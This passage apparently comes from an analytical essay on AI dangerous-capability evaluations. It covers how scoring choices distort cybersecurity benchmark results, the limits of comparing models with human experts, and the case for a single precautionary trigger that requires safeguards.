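These summaries are useful only if the scores behind them are sound. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 23 tasks. They found that a single choice in the setup or scoring could change a model's result by more than 80 percentage points.

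| Model and test | Under one choice | Under another |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, identifying the causes of software flaws | 100.0%, counting only readable answers | 0.2%, counting all 1,000 questions |
| GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3%, with a limit of 5 tokens per answer | 81.4%, with a limit of 16 |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3%, requiring an exact match | 80.0%, requiring only the start to match |

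Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, both correct. GPT-5.4's limit was below its hosting service's minimum, so every request failed. Its 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers.

Such scoring choices make it hard to interpret an average of unlike tasks. Under the original scoring rules, Gemma-4 scored 100.0% on causes of flaws and 9.5% on SecEval, for an average of 55%. With consistent rules it scored 71% and 78%, so the apparent strength and weakness both disappeared. Two other benchmarks ask models to rate the severity of flaws, but one reports an error, where lower is better, and the other a percentage, where higher is better. If those two numbers were averaged, larger errors would raise a model's score.

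When Berriche and colleagues standardized the rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. They admit that some of their choices are open to dispute, such as using a language model to extract and judge answers. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and analysis, so they provide little direct evidence of a model's ability to attack. But similar faults in a dangerous-capability test could produce a score of 0.3% instead of 81.4% and lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

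### Whether experts' scores are a fair comparison

OpenAI compares Astra with human experts, which assumes that equal scores mean the same thing for people and models. Its virology baseline comes from a study of 36 virologists, who averaged 22%. Astra might beat them through wide reading and still give poor advice about a problem that takes laboratory experience to recognize. Students and chatbots that took the same chemistry exam had similar total scores but differed greatly on particular questions. The system card's biology section doesn't report a test of whether virologists and Astra also differ from question to question.

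Some published analyses address parts of this question. The DIF tests on HarmBench compared models from different developers, but they measured refusal, not dangerous ability. Berriche and colleagues found that a single component explained 95% of the variation in scores across their 23 tasks, and they measured how well the tasks agreed in ranking models. They did not compare equally able models item by item, so neither of their analyses tests invariance. Their ten models also ranged from small to leading, which makes a single component look larger.

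Invariance tests are difficult to run when the questions are secret, and developers have good reason not to publish dangerous ones. Reflection left several key points out of the scoring guide for its human trial so that the guide would not be dangerous. Outsiders who had only a table of passes and fails could detect differential item functioning (DIF) but could not explain it.

The samples are also far too small to detect most DIF, since Reflection compared only 13 models and Meta only four. On some of Reflection's tests, the human experts answered only questions in their own specialties, so they did not take the same test as the models. Saturation further reduces the number of useful questions.

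If one developer trains its models to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, those questions will seem unusually hard for its models when refusals count as wrong, and unusually easy when they count as right. Testing a version without refusal training would avoid this problem, but outside evaluators often can't access one.

### The case for one precautionary trigger

Because it is so unclear what these scores mean, there is a good case for a single precautionary trigger, a test result after which the developer must add safeguards even though nobody has yet proved the danger. If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Few tests can show that the chance is lower than that, so in practice the developer would have to restrict the model unless it could rule out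 the danger.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After a few days of internal test results and expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then confirmed the level after further testing.

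A shared trigger would also treat companies alike. It would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 completed two attacks in ten attempts and received safeguards under OpenAI's High level. Mythos Preview completed six but crossed no formal cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none, though a company can restrict a model without one.

A rule based on what a developer can't rule out may never stop applying. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution in 2025, and it has done the same with Astra. Once the rule covers every new model, it still justifies safeguards, but it no longer helps decide which model is more dangerous or where its safeguards are weakest. Developers need separate results for that. After Gupta and colleagues found uplift in the radiological domain, the developer trained the model not to give that kind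 of help and updated its content filters. In repeat tests, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.
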